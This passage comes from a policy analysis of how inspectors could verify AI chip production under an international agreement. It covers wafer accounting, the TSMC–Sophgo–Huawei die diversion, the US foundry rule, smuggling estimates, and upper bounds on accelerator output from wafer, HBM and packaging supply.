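That outside record would disappear if the fab and the scanner maker answered to the same government. SMIC makes N+3 chips with tools bought before 2022 and some domestic ones, according to Tom's Hardware. MERICS, a German research institute on China, notes that SMIC tested a Chinese-made immersion scanner in September 2025. As Chinese fabs replace imported machines, inspectors will have fewer foreign suppliers to ask.

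A counter's total also has errors that a wafer count doesn't. When a layer comes out badly aligned, the fab strips off the resist and prints it again. If 2% of the example fab's 250,000 passes are repeats, that is 5,000 passes. An operator could report 5,000 repeats, make none, and use the passes for about 330 advanced wafers, much as someone could hide stolen plutonium within the measurement error.

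Inspectors could close this gap with a sealed sensor at each scanner that reads the code on every wafer as it enters. The sensors would record 20 passes for each of the 330 wafers, where the declared process needs 5, while legitimate repeats would add only one or two. The sensors would not need access to the mask or the settings. They would reveal how many critical passes a process takes, but companies that take chips apart can already determine that number for products on sale. TechInsights, for example, sells a reconstruction of the complete set of masks behind the Kirin 9030 Pro.

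Baker suggests putting "in-line instrumentation" on chip-making machines or their power systems to catch a fab that declares its machines but under-reports what they make. Baker thinks a combination of measures that includes this instrumentation could detect at least 90% of attempted violations, but bases that judgement on the good record of similar methods in nuclear arms control, not on trials in a fab. The instruments are meant to measure production levels rather than identify the manufacturing process, and Baker doesn't specify what they would record.

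The choice between machines and power systems matters because a power meter can show that a fab is running but would be poor evidence of which process a wafer received. Much of the electricity goes to air conditioning, pumps and other systems that run whatever the fab is making. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* similarly rates technological readiness as high for verifying that a fab has shut down, but only medium for surveillance and inspection of a working one. A medium rating means that significant effort is still necessary.

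The cost is also uncertain. Baker estimates that inspections for an AI agreement would cost about as much as nuclear ones, relative to the world economy, but assumes that inspectors can check a fab's output without interrupting production. If they can't, Baker warns, the cost could be much higher. Reading wafer codes at the scanner's entrance shouldn't interrupt production, but the operator would have to let outsiders attach equipment to some of the most delicate machines in the fab.

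### Where the parallel with separative work fails

The separative work needed for a given amount of product depends only on the weights and enrichments of the uranium, not on the enrichment method, so inspectors can apply one formula to every plant. But the number of scanner passes needed to reach a given density depends on how the wafer is made. One EUV pass can replace several immersion passes, and TSMC's N6, which can use EUV, reaches nearly the same density as SMIC's N+3 with simpler patterning. A limit of 20 passes per wafer might therefore catch SMIC's process but miss a better one that needs fewer passes. Inspectors would need a separate figure for each process and type of scanner, and would have to revise it whenever the manufacturer changed its method.

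SMIC can also double the number of lines on a layer with little or no extra scanner time, because the additional work is done in deposition and etching machines. If an agreement limited only scanner passes, manufacturers would have a reason to shift as much work as possible to those machines. Installing counters on them would help, but a fab has many more of these machines than scanners, and they are used for almost every product it makes.

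Separative work is also directly tied to enrichment, the property that makes uranium dangerous, whereas scanner passes indicate only how finely a fab can print. Huawei's Kirin 9030 and its latest Ascend accelerators are both made on N+3, and Tom's Hardware notes that phone processors and accelerators compete for the same SMIC capacity. A sensor that counted every pass correctly could establish that 5,000 wafers went through N+3, but inspectors would still have to find out how many carried accelerators.

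## Establishing who ordered the wafers and where the chips went

Inspectors could know the process and design of every wafer in a fab and still miss a violation, because the chips may go to someone other than the declared customer. In 2024, a die that TSMC had apparently made for one Chinese company turned up in an accelerator sold by another. This case is the closest thing so far to a real test of what a fab's production records can prove.

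### The Sophgo case

US export controls stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei because TSMC's machines contain American technology. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. It accepted an order for an AI chip from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Clarke points out in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo was not on a US restricted list at the time.

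In October 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* reported that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found a TSMC die inside. The die reportedly matched the one Sophgo had ordered. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, informed the US and Taiwan. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

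Reuters (2025) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping China chips at 7 nanometres or below that were suitable for AI, and in January 2025 put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei. By April, two people familiar with the investigation thought TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, since the regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. Commerce had taken no public action against TSMC by then.

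Published estimates of the number of dies differ. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American research institute RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million dies that matched Sophgo's design. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that there were more than two million and that Huawei had all of them, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

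Much of this evidence comes from unnamed officials, but the physical evidence that TSMC made the dies is strong. In 2025, TechInsights again found TSMC dies, this time in multiple samples of the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The public evidence for Sophgo's role is weaker because it rests on reports that two designs matched, and outsiders have not seen those designs.

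Two million dies would be enough to exceed any of the limits on computing speed discussed earlier. The 910C joins two 910B dies in one package, and CSIS's industry sources said about 75% of the packages survive assembly. Two million dies would therefore make about 750,000 working accelerators. CSIS puts each at roughly 60% of an H100 for running AI models, so together they would match about 450,000 H100s, more than four times the highest limit. They would be less useful for training, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly found Ascend chips unattractive for it.

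### What a wafer account would have shown

The 910B die has an area of about 666 square millimetres. CSIS estimates that about 80 fit on a wafer, and the formula used earlier for the H100 gives the same number. If every die worked, two million dies would take 25,000 wafers and three million would take 37,500. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, if only flawless dies were usable, the totals would be about 49,000 and 73,000 wafers.

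That is two to six weeks' production at the example fab, and none of it had to be missing. The wafers were ordinary customer production, so the fab would have counted them as started and then as finished, and its accounts would have balanced. Cameras at the gates would have recorded normal shipments.

More detailed records would have been more useful. The table below shows what each type of record could have revealed, inferred from published facts because TSMC's records are not public.

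| Record | Likely entry | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started, finished and scrapped | Tens of thousands of wafers, with none missing | None |
| Manufacturing process | An advanced TSMC process | Little, because many other products use such processes |
| Design | A 666 mm² die for AI | Strong, if the customer is Chinese |
| Declared customer | Sophgo, a company based in China | Strong, if the design is an AI chip |
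| Final user | Unknown to the fab | None, unless someone investigates |

Inspectors could have questioned the order without discovering Huawei's involvement, because the combination of the design and the declared customer was a warning sign, even though neither was unusual alone. Heim argues that TSMC should not have made this design for any company headquartered in China, given the risk that the chips would reach a restricted buyer.

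Heim's argument depends on TSMC knowing what the chip could do. TSMC knew the size of the die because it manufactured it. But a contract can forbid a fab from analysing a customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file. Sophgo could also have described the chip as slower than it was.

The teardown showed that Huawei's accelerator contained a TSMC die, which no production record had indicated, but only after TSMC had made millions of them. Taking apart one accelerator also could not show how many dies Huawei had. Once inspectors knew which design to look for, they could have used a wafer account to add up every wafer that carried it and replace estimates of two or three million dies with a firm upper bound. TSMC could presumably do this from its own records, but an outside inspector would need access to them.

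A similar account at SMIC would not have included these dies. Any estimate of how many accelerators Huawei can assemble has to include dies from abroad as well as those from Chinese fabs.

### The foundry rule

The US government responded to the case by changing what chip manufacturers must find out about their orders. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which became known as the foundry rule.

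BIS had told manufacturers to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. This warning missed chips that had fewer transistors but were still fast enough to need a licence, and a customer could avoid it by ordering a die just below the limit and having another company build it into a faster package. BIS also concluded that manufacturers couldn't rely on customers to describe their chips truthfully.

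The foundry rule reverses the burden of proof. BIS now presumes that a logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip if the manufacturer made it at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors, such as those with raised fins. The manufacturer must treat it as restricted unless one of the following applies:

- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the conditions to count as "authorized".
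- The manufacturer packages the chip itself, outside Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS makes the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS chose these measures because a manufacturer can check them. The node is "immediately verifiable by the foundry", and the manufacturer and the packaging company can work together to determine the number of transistors.

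Nobody has to count individual transistors. The rule uses an approximation:

approximate transistor count = transistors per mm² that the process allows × die area in mm²

The manufacturer then adds up the results for the dies in the package. The following table applies the formula to chips already discussed, assuming 90 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 7-nanometre process and 140 million for its 5-nanometre one. BIS did not publish these examples.

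| Chip | Die area (mm²) | Approximate transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Apple A16 phone processor | 113 | 16 billion |
| One Ascend 910B die | 666 | 60 billion |
| NVIDIA H100 | 814 | 114 billion |
| Eight computing dies of an AMD MI300X | 920 | 129 billion |

The formula clearly separates the phone processor from the accelerators. It overestimates the H100's transistor count, which NVIDIA gives as 80 billion, but overestimating is the safer error. Adding up the transistors on all the dies in a package also helps with accelerators like the MI300X. A limit on single dies would miss it, because each of its computing dies has only about 16 billion transistors, the same as the phone chip. The total is reliable only if the packaging company honestly reports how many dies are in each package, so BIS accepts attestations only from companies it has vetted.

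Sophgo's order would have failed this test even if no one had known about Huawei's involvement. The die has 60 billion transistors, twice the limit, and a company headquartered in China cannot be an approved or authorised designer, so TSMC would have needed a licence.

A better-disguised front company might have passed. BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Apple, AMD and NVIDIA. Until April 2026, other designers counted as authorised if they were headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, had no parent company in China, and agreed to give information to the manufacturer. Since then they have also had to apply for approval, and their authorised status lasts only 180 days from the application. A company in Taiwan with a hidden Chinese owner could have met the formal conditions for over a year. CSIS also warns that an approved designer might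 be tempted to pass chips on to Huawei because the revenue would be enormous.

To make such fronts easier to spot, BIS requires quarterly reports from manufacturers on their authorised designers. Each report names the designer and its products, gives the quantity sold, and includes a vetting form with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight company or whether someone appears to be overpaying. BIS put this duty on manufacturers because only a few can make such chips, far fewer than the designers and packaging companies they work with.

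Unlike a bare wafer count, the quarterly reports combine quantity, design and customer. An inspector could check them against wafer records. If a manufacturer reported selling 100,000 dies of one design and each wafer held 80, it must have finished at least 1,250 wafers of that design. If the fab's records showed 3,000, the operator would have to explain what happened to the other 140,000 dies.

An AI agreement could also adopt the presumption, by assuming that every wafer from an advanced process holds accelerators until the operator proves otherwise. The list of trusted companies would be harder to copy. The US government drew it up alone and excludes companies based in China, and China would be very unlikely to accept that in a joint agreement. The foundry rule covers only exports, so it would not apply if a fab made chips for a designer in its own country.

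### Changes since 2025

It has been unclear for much of the foundry rule's life whether it was in force. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS describes that month's announcement as ending another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The foundry rule relied on that worldwide requirement, so the two accounts may describe the same decision.

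In August 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to BIS asking it to make clear that the foundry rule still applied. He argued that the announcement had left it uncertain whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. He also asked whether BIS had found any chips diverted because manufacturers had ignored the rule.

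BIS tightened the rule three months later with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and gives designers in countries where advanced AI chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Foreign manufacturers must also investigate whether anyone in China or another embargoed country owns or controls their customers, even indirectly. That is the right check for a company like Sophgo, but a manufacturer may be unable to identify an owner who wants to stay hidden.

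### Where the chips go next

Most smuggled accelerators were made for genuine customers and diverted only after leaving the fab. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them were H100s, they would have come from about 9,000 to 16,000 wafers, and TSMC could have accounted for every one. The estimate is uncertain because some smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. The total depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, so if that share is a tenth, the total is ten times the minimum.

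In an interview with Tavenner, Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explained why the chips are easy to divert. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is another chance to send it elsewhere. Most of this happens outside the United States, where American investigators have less power to act.

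Even without smuggling, outsiders know far more about who owns the chips than about where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* reports figures from Epoch AI for the 20.2 million frontier AI chips made so far:

| Status | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, without a named company | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Smaller or unknown owners elsewhere | 3.36 million | 17% |
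| In data centres that Epoch AI has identified | about 3 million | 15% |

The first three rows add up to the total, apart from rounding, and the last overlaps with them. At least 12.6 million chips therefore have a known owner but are not in an identified data centre. They are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources such as permits and satellite images. Inspectors with a right to ask the owners could presumably find many more sites. But tracing chips to a company still leaves many of them to be located.

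The IAEA keeps track of nuclear material as it moves by comparing the sender's records with the receiver's. Under INFCIRC/153, the exporting country is responsible for the material until the importing country takes over, which must happen by the time it arrives, so one of them is always responsible for it. A chip that leaves TSMC enters no such system. Its next owner may keep good records, but no inspector compares them with the previous owner's.

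Even when authorities check chips, a serial number alone is weak evidence. CSIS cites an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers expecting an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers. Inspectors who checked only the number of servers and their serial numbers would have found nothing wrong.

### What a fab account could repair

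The Sophgo case and the smuggling of NVIDIA chips both got accelerators to prohibited recipients, but they need different remedies. With Sophgo, the false information was in the order itself, so the fab could have questioned it. An account that linked every wafer to a design, an ordering company, that company's owners and a delivery address would have given inspectors good reason to stop the order early. If a more convincing front company had gone undetected at first, the account would still have limited the damage, because inspectors could have traced every die of that design once they learned the truth.

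A fab account is much less useful against smuggling. It can give inspectors a complete list of the dies that left the factory, each linked to its wafer, so they know how many chips they should be able to find. Without such a list, they could not tell a missing chip from one that never existed. But they can't tell from the list that a reseller in a third country has sent its servers to China, which investigators usually learn from later records. In the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under criminal investigation, Commerce officials asked NVIDIA for its sales records and then inspected the company with the Singaporean police, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

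A closer copy of the nuclear system would make every company that holds advanced dies keep its own account. This is an extension of the IAEA's method, not a published proposal, but it would have exposed Sophgo quickly. TSMC would have reported shipping two million dies, and Sophgo, or whichever company packaged them for it, would have had to report receiving them. Inspectors could then have asked to see them. If Sophgo had claimed to have sold them, the buyers would have had to account for them too. Inspectors could have followed the sales until they either found the chips or reached a company that couldn't show where they were. This would require inspections inside China, which an AI agreement might allow but US export controls do not.

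CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends a simpler approach for finished accelerators, which is to make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if it changes hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. It would check each chip's location by timing signals between the chip and trusted servers, and send inspectors when the result looked wrong. This removes the need to trust every reseller's records. The method doesn't work for bare dies like those in the Sophgo case, which can't answer a signal until someone has packaged them and put them in a server.

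The data centres to check would far outnumber the fabs. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. Only a handful of factories make the chips that fill them, so recording a chip's identity and buyer before it leaves the factory is far easier than reconstructing them afterwards.

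## Calculating the most AI chips a wafer count allows

Inspectors can calculate the most accelerators a fab could have made from a count of its advanced wafers, even if they don't know which design each wafer carries or who ordered it. The operator can't raise that maximum by lying about designs or customers. This is the best argument for counting wafers, but no published proposal develops it in detail, so the calculations below are reconstructed from industry figures.

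### The formula and its assumptions

The upper bound is:

most accelerators = (wafers × dies per wafer × yield + stored and imported dies) / dies per accelerator

Suppose the example fab starts 50,000 advanced wafers in a month. Each wafer has room for 64 dies of about 800 square millimetres, and NVIDIA's newest accelerators use two such dies each. If every die works and the operator has no other dies, the wafers are enough for 1.6 million accelerators. This is an upper limit, and the fab may have made none.

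A maximum calculated this way can prove compliance but not a violation. If an agreement allowed the fab two million accelerators a month, inspectors could certify that it had complied without seeing any chip designs. If the limit were 100,000, they would know only that a violation was possible. A pilot line that starts 3,000 wafers a month could make at most 96,000 accelerators a month, so inspectors could confirm from the wafer count alone that it was within the 100,000 limit.

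The bound holds for a whole country only if the account includes every fab that could make the chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks governments can monitor new production while so few fabs and suppliers exist, and considers this much easier than finding chips already sold. Monitoring would become harder if the supply chain spread. Barnett also says someone might find a way to make AI chips without huge fabs, but thinks this is unlikely soon because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. A more immediate problem is that Huawei is building its own fabs. SemiAnalysis cited reports that their combined output could exceed SMIC's, so a count at SMIC alone could miss a large part of China's production.

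Inspectors also need to count actual wafers, because a fab may produce more than its stated capacity. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines at more than 100% of capacity in the second half of 2026, and to move the processing of some layers to other fabs. Estimates from outside the fab are not precise enough either. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by an assumed price per wafer, which gives about 1.28 million 3-nanometre wafers for 2025. Another firm's estimate is 93,000 wafers lower, a difference of less than 8%, but that many wafers could hold the dies for three million accelerators.

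The sum should also include stored dies and part-finished wafers. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. If SMIC starts 20,000 advanced wafers a month, about 160,000 are partway through production or packaging at any time, and a count that included only future wafer starts would miss them all.

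The parties may also build up stocks before an agreement takes effect. In December 2024, the US government announced controls on HBM sales to China that required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, according to SemiAnalysis. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI development might stockpile computing power in the same way.

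The last assumption is that nobody has understated the yield. Inspectors can avoid relying on the operator's figure by assuming that every die works, but this loosens the bound. Epoch AI puts typical yields on advanced processes at 50% to 85%, so the bound would be 1.2 to 2 times what the fab could make.

### How loose the limit is

The share of advanced wafers that carry AI chips matters more than the yield. If the declared share is a tenth, actual output could be up to ten times the declared output, because the other nine-tenths of the wafers might secretly carry AI chips too. If the declared share is half, actual output could be up to twice as high as declared.

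A tenth is close to the real share for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used about 12% of the world's wafers from the 3- to 5-nanometre processes that year. Epoch AI's methodology for a related dataset gives about 10%. The estimates differ mainly because the first uses a total supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers and the second uses about 3.8 million. Both imply that AI chips took roughly 400,000 wafers.

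The share has since risen steeply on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, because all the main accelerator families are moving to it. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI-related chips take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and forecast 86% for 2027. These figures include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI data centres, so the share for accelerators alone is lower. They also leave out the 5-nanometre family, which TSMC still uses to make NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators.

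| AI share of wafers | Bound as a multiple of declared output | The same, if inspectors assume every die works but only 60% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (3 to 5 nm, 2025) | 10 | 17 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.3 |
| 60% (TSMC 3 nm, 2026) | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 86% (TSMC 3 nm, 2027 forecast) | 1.2 | 1.9 |

A wafer count therefore becomes more informative as AI chips displace phone chips. By 2027, almost every 3-nanometre wafer will probably carry chips for AI data centres, so the count alone will be a fair estimate of AI production on that process. But many phone chips are moving to the 2-nanometre process, where the count would again be a poor estimate. Inspectors would need to count wafers separately for each process to benefit from the better 3-nanometre estimate.

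Chiam and colleagues also calculate how many AI chips TSMC could make from wafers it has set aside for phones. They estimate that phone chips account for 437,000 of the 3-nanometre wafers started in 2026. Moving a quarter of these to AI would produce about 700,000 more of NVIDIA's Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUs. A wafer count couldn't detect this switch, because the total number of wafer starts would stay the same.

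Their estimate is about six Rubins per wafer, whereas the upper bound assumes 32. Imperfect yields explain some of the difference. The rest may be due to wafer area used for other chips in a Rubin system that are made with the same process, such as its main processor and network switches. A violator could buy or make simpler versions of those chips elsewhere, so inspectors would be unwise to use the lower figure, even if it is a better forecast of what TSMC would do.

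### Adding memory and packaging

AI accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which have far fewer other uses than wafers do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes both as produced almost exclusively for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers used over 90% of both in 2025. Inspectors who counted wafers, HBM and packaging could calculate the most chips each would allow and use the smallest number.

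Most advanced packaging for accelerators uses a TSMC method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It connects the processor dies and HBM through an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries wiring. TSMC makes the interposers on separate 300 mm wafers, so analysts measure packaging capacity in wafers too.

The example below uses estimated 2026 supply and an accelerator like Rubin, with two 800 mm² dies and 288 GB of HBM in eight stacks.

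- **Processor wafers:** TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026) relays a report that TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity would grow from about 125,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026. With steady growth, that is about 1.83 million wafers over the year.
- **HBM:** Chiam and colleagues equate 27.7 billion gigabits of memory with nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026, so the total is about 35 billion gigabits, or 4.4 billion gigabytes.
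- **Packaging:** Epoch AI collects estimates of CoWoS capacity that average 70,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025 and 100,000 for the end of 2026. That gives about 1.02 million wafers over the year. The two dies and eight stacks, at 11 by 11 mm each, cover about 2,570 square millimetres, so the formula for dies per wafer gives about 14 packages.

| Input | Supply in 2026 | Most accelerators |
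|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers | 1.83 million | 59 million |
| HBM | 4.4 billion GB | 15 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 1.02 million | 14 million |

Counting memory and packaging cuts the limit from 59 million accelerators to 14 million. The reduction is greater if inspectors include the 5-nanometre family, which can also make accelerators. If that family's output only matched the 2.4 million wafers of 2025, the limit from processor wafers would rise to about 135 million accelerators. The memory and packaging limits would stay the same, because an accelerator needs both whichever process made its dies.

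The result is also plausible. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 and assumes that it uses 52% of the world's HBM, which would be enough for nearly eight million Rubins. The limit is within a factor of two of expected production, much closer than a limit calculated from processor wafers alone could be.

Chiam and colleagues call processor wafers the main bottleneck in 2026 and say that packaging is easing. This is consistent with the table because they mean the wafers that AI companies can get while phone makers take a large part of the output. For an upper bound, inspectors have to assume that a government could take every phone wafer for accelerators, in which case memory and packaging would run out first.

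The HBM limit depends on how much memory a violator puts in each accelerator. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA is considering versions of its next flagship with as little as 192 GB because memory is so scarce. At 192 GB each, the same supply would be enough for 23 million accelerators. An inspector should assume the smallest amount of memory a chip would need to be useful for the activity the agreement forbids.

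### When a substitute breaks the limit

A limit based on HBM is valid only while every accelerator that matters needs HBM, and this can change within months. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis argued that Huawei would run short of HBM, and that slower types of memory were unsuitable for training leading language models with modern methods or for running models at scale. By the first quarter of 2026, Huawei was mass-producing the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses one of those slower types. Epoch AI thinks its memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

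Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of these chips in 2026, half of Epoch AI's estimate of its total output. Counting HBM would have missed all of them. The chip has the same processor dies as the Ascend 950DT but only 40% of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from memory. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage when a model reads a user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of computing but comparatively little bandwidth.

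The 950PR invalidates the HBM limit if the agreement restricts operations per second, as the draft treaty on superintelligence does for clusters, because each 950PR then counts as much as a 950DT. If the agreement restricts only training, the 950PR's slower memory is a handicap, but inspectors would need tests to show how large.

Verifiers could try to fix the limit by counting LPDDR as well. At 128 GB each, 750,000 950PR chips would use as much memory as 16 million phones with 6 GB each. That amount would be hard to notice in the phone market, so a limit that included LPDDR would be about as loose as one based on wafers.

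An agreement should define the memory by its bandwidth, not by the manufacturer's name for it, because names can be unreliable. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei announced its own "HBM" with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, the same as the 950PR's. It can also be unclear who makes the memory. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet, while Huawei ships its own without naming a supplier. Inspectors who added up the output of known Chinese manufacturers would find almost no HBM, even though the chips on sale contain it.

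Packaging has substitutes as well. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* lists SPIL, Amkor and Intel as companies receiving orders that TSMC can't handle. SPIL and Amkor are contract packagers that can do similar work, so inspectors could add their wafers to the count. Intel's EMIB method joins dies with small silicon bridges and needs no full interposer, so a count of interposer wafers would miss chips packaged this way. Chiam and colleagues report that Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are already adopting EMIB to different degrees. The 14 million in the example is therefore a limit for TSMC alone, and the world limit is higher.

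Inspectors could avoid the problem with EMIB by counting finished packages from every method, as long as they knew of every packaging plant. That would be harder in China, where Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength and names three large companies, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian.

### Estimating Huawei's output from outside

Analysts without access to the fabs of Huawei's suppliers have tried to estimate how many accelerators the company makes. Their results show how much an outsider can learn from wafer capacity, yield and memory supply.

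Wafer capacity alone gives a very high maximum. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. At 80 dies per wafer and two dies per Ascend 910C, that is enough for about 29 million accelerators a year if every die works. Nikkei Asia's figure of just under 20,000 wafers a month gives nearly ten million. Neither number is a forecast, because SMIC has customers other than Huawei, which designs the 910C. One is Cambricon, another Chinese designer, which is targeting half a million AI chips for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

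SemiAnalysis narrowed the range by estimating how many of SMIC's wafers would go to Ascend chips and how many dies would work. On that basis, SMIC could supply over five million 910Cs in 2026 if memory supply were not a limit. But SemiAnalysis thought CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could produce only about two million HBM stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. It therefore expected Huawei's output to fall once foreign HBM ran out.

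Epoch AI later built an estimate for 2026 from each source of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are close to SemiAnalysis's forecast, so its estimate of domestic HBM has been fairly accurate so far. Its forecast for total output looks much too low, mainly because Huawei found another kind of memory and still had a stockpile.

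Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because half of the total is itself a reported Huawei plan. The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI looked for unusual revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, treated the excess as smuggled HBM, and converted it to gigabytes at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

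Other published figures are much lower. In mid-2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, said Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output.

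| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, cited by CEPA | at most 200,000 | none |
| Bloomberg, relayed by IEEE ComSoc | about 300,000 (910C only) | about 600,000 (910C only) |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000, of which 653,000 are 910Cs | 250,000 to 300,000 (910Cs with Chinese HBM) |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The highest figure for 2025 is four times the lowest. SemiAnalysis called the figure of 200,000 significantly off the mark. Part of the gap could come from the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, which a forecast of Chinese production would leave out. SemiAnalysis's numbers have also changed. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* used SemiAnalysis data to project 1.9 million Ascend chips for 2024 and 2025 together, but SemiAnalysis's figures from September 2025 add up to 1.3 million.

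Inspectors inside SMIC could settle some of these disputes, such as whether it starts 20,000 or 60,000 advanced wafers a month. CSIS expects China to keep both capacity and yields secret. But even an exact count of 20,000 a month would allow more than six times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output. Most of the uncertainty in that estimate is about memory, which counting processor wafers would not reduce.

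### Halts, caps and rules about designs

The bound is most useful when an agreement stops all advanced chip production. Any new wafer entering the line is then a violation, and inspectors don't need to know its design or the fab's yield. They still need a rule for wafers already in production. The example fab has 150,000 wafers in its line, which could continue to come out for three months after the last start and supply up to 4.8 million two-die accelerators.

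Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that the concentrated supply chain makes halting production feasible as a last resort. They would also halt any fab that inspectors can't track. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could be severe. In 2025, stopping every advanced line would have stopped about nine wafers of other products for each wafer of accelerators. On TSMC's 3-nanometre lines in 2027, only about one wafer in seven would be for something other than AI.

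Governments could do less damage by halting HBM production and advanced packaging, since phones need neither. But this would leave chips like the 950PR in production unless the halt also covered their memory and packaging.

The draft treaty on superintelligence favors letting production continue under monitoring, because its drafters see large benefits in permitted uses of AI chips. Even under its fallback, a ban on all new AI chips, inspectors would have to confirm that fabs either make only non-AI chips or have closed. A wafer count is enough to verify a closed fab, which should produce zero wafers, but it can't establish that a fab still making phone chips is complying with the ban.

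A cap on all advanced wafers also suits the method, because inspectors would count exactly what the agreement limits, but the number is hard to choose. To guarantee that a year's 3-nanometre wafers made no more than a million two-die accelerators, the parties would have to allow only about 31,000 wafers, less than 2% of the 2026 total. This would shut down most phone-chip production on that process. A cap at the current level would be easier to accept, but manufacturers could still shift wafers to AI. If the AI share rose from 60% to 86%, as forecast, AI-related wafers would increase by more than 40% under an unchanged cap.

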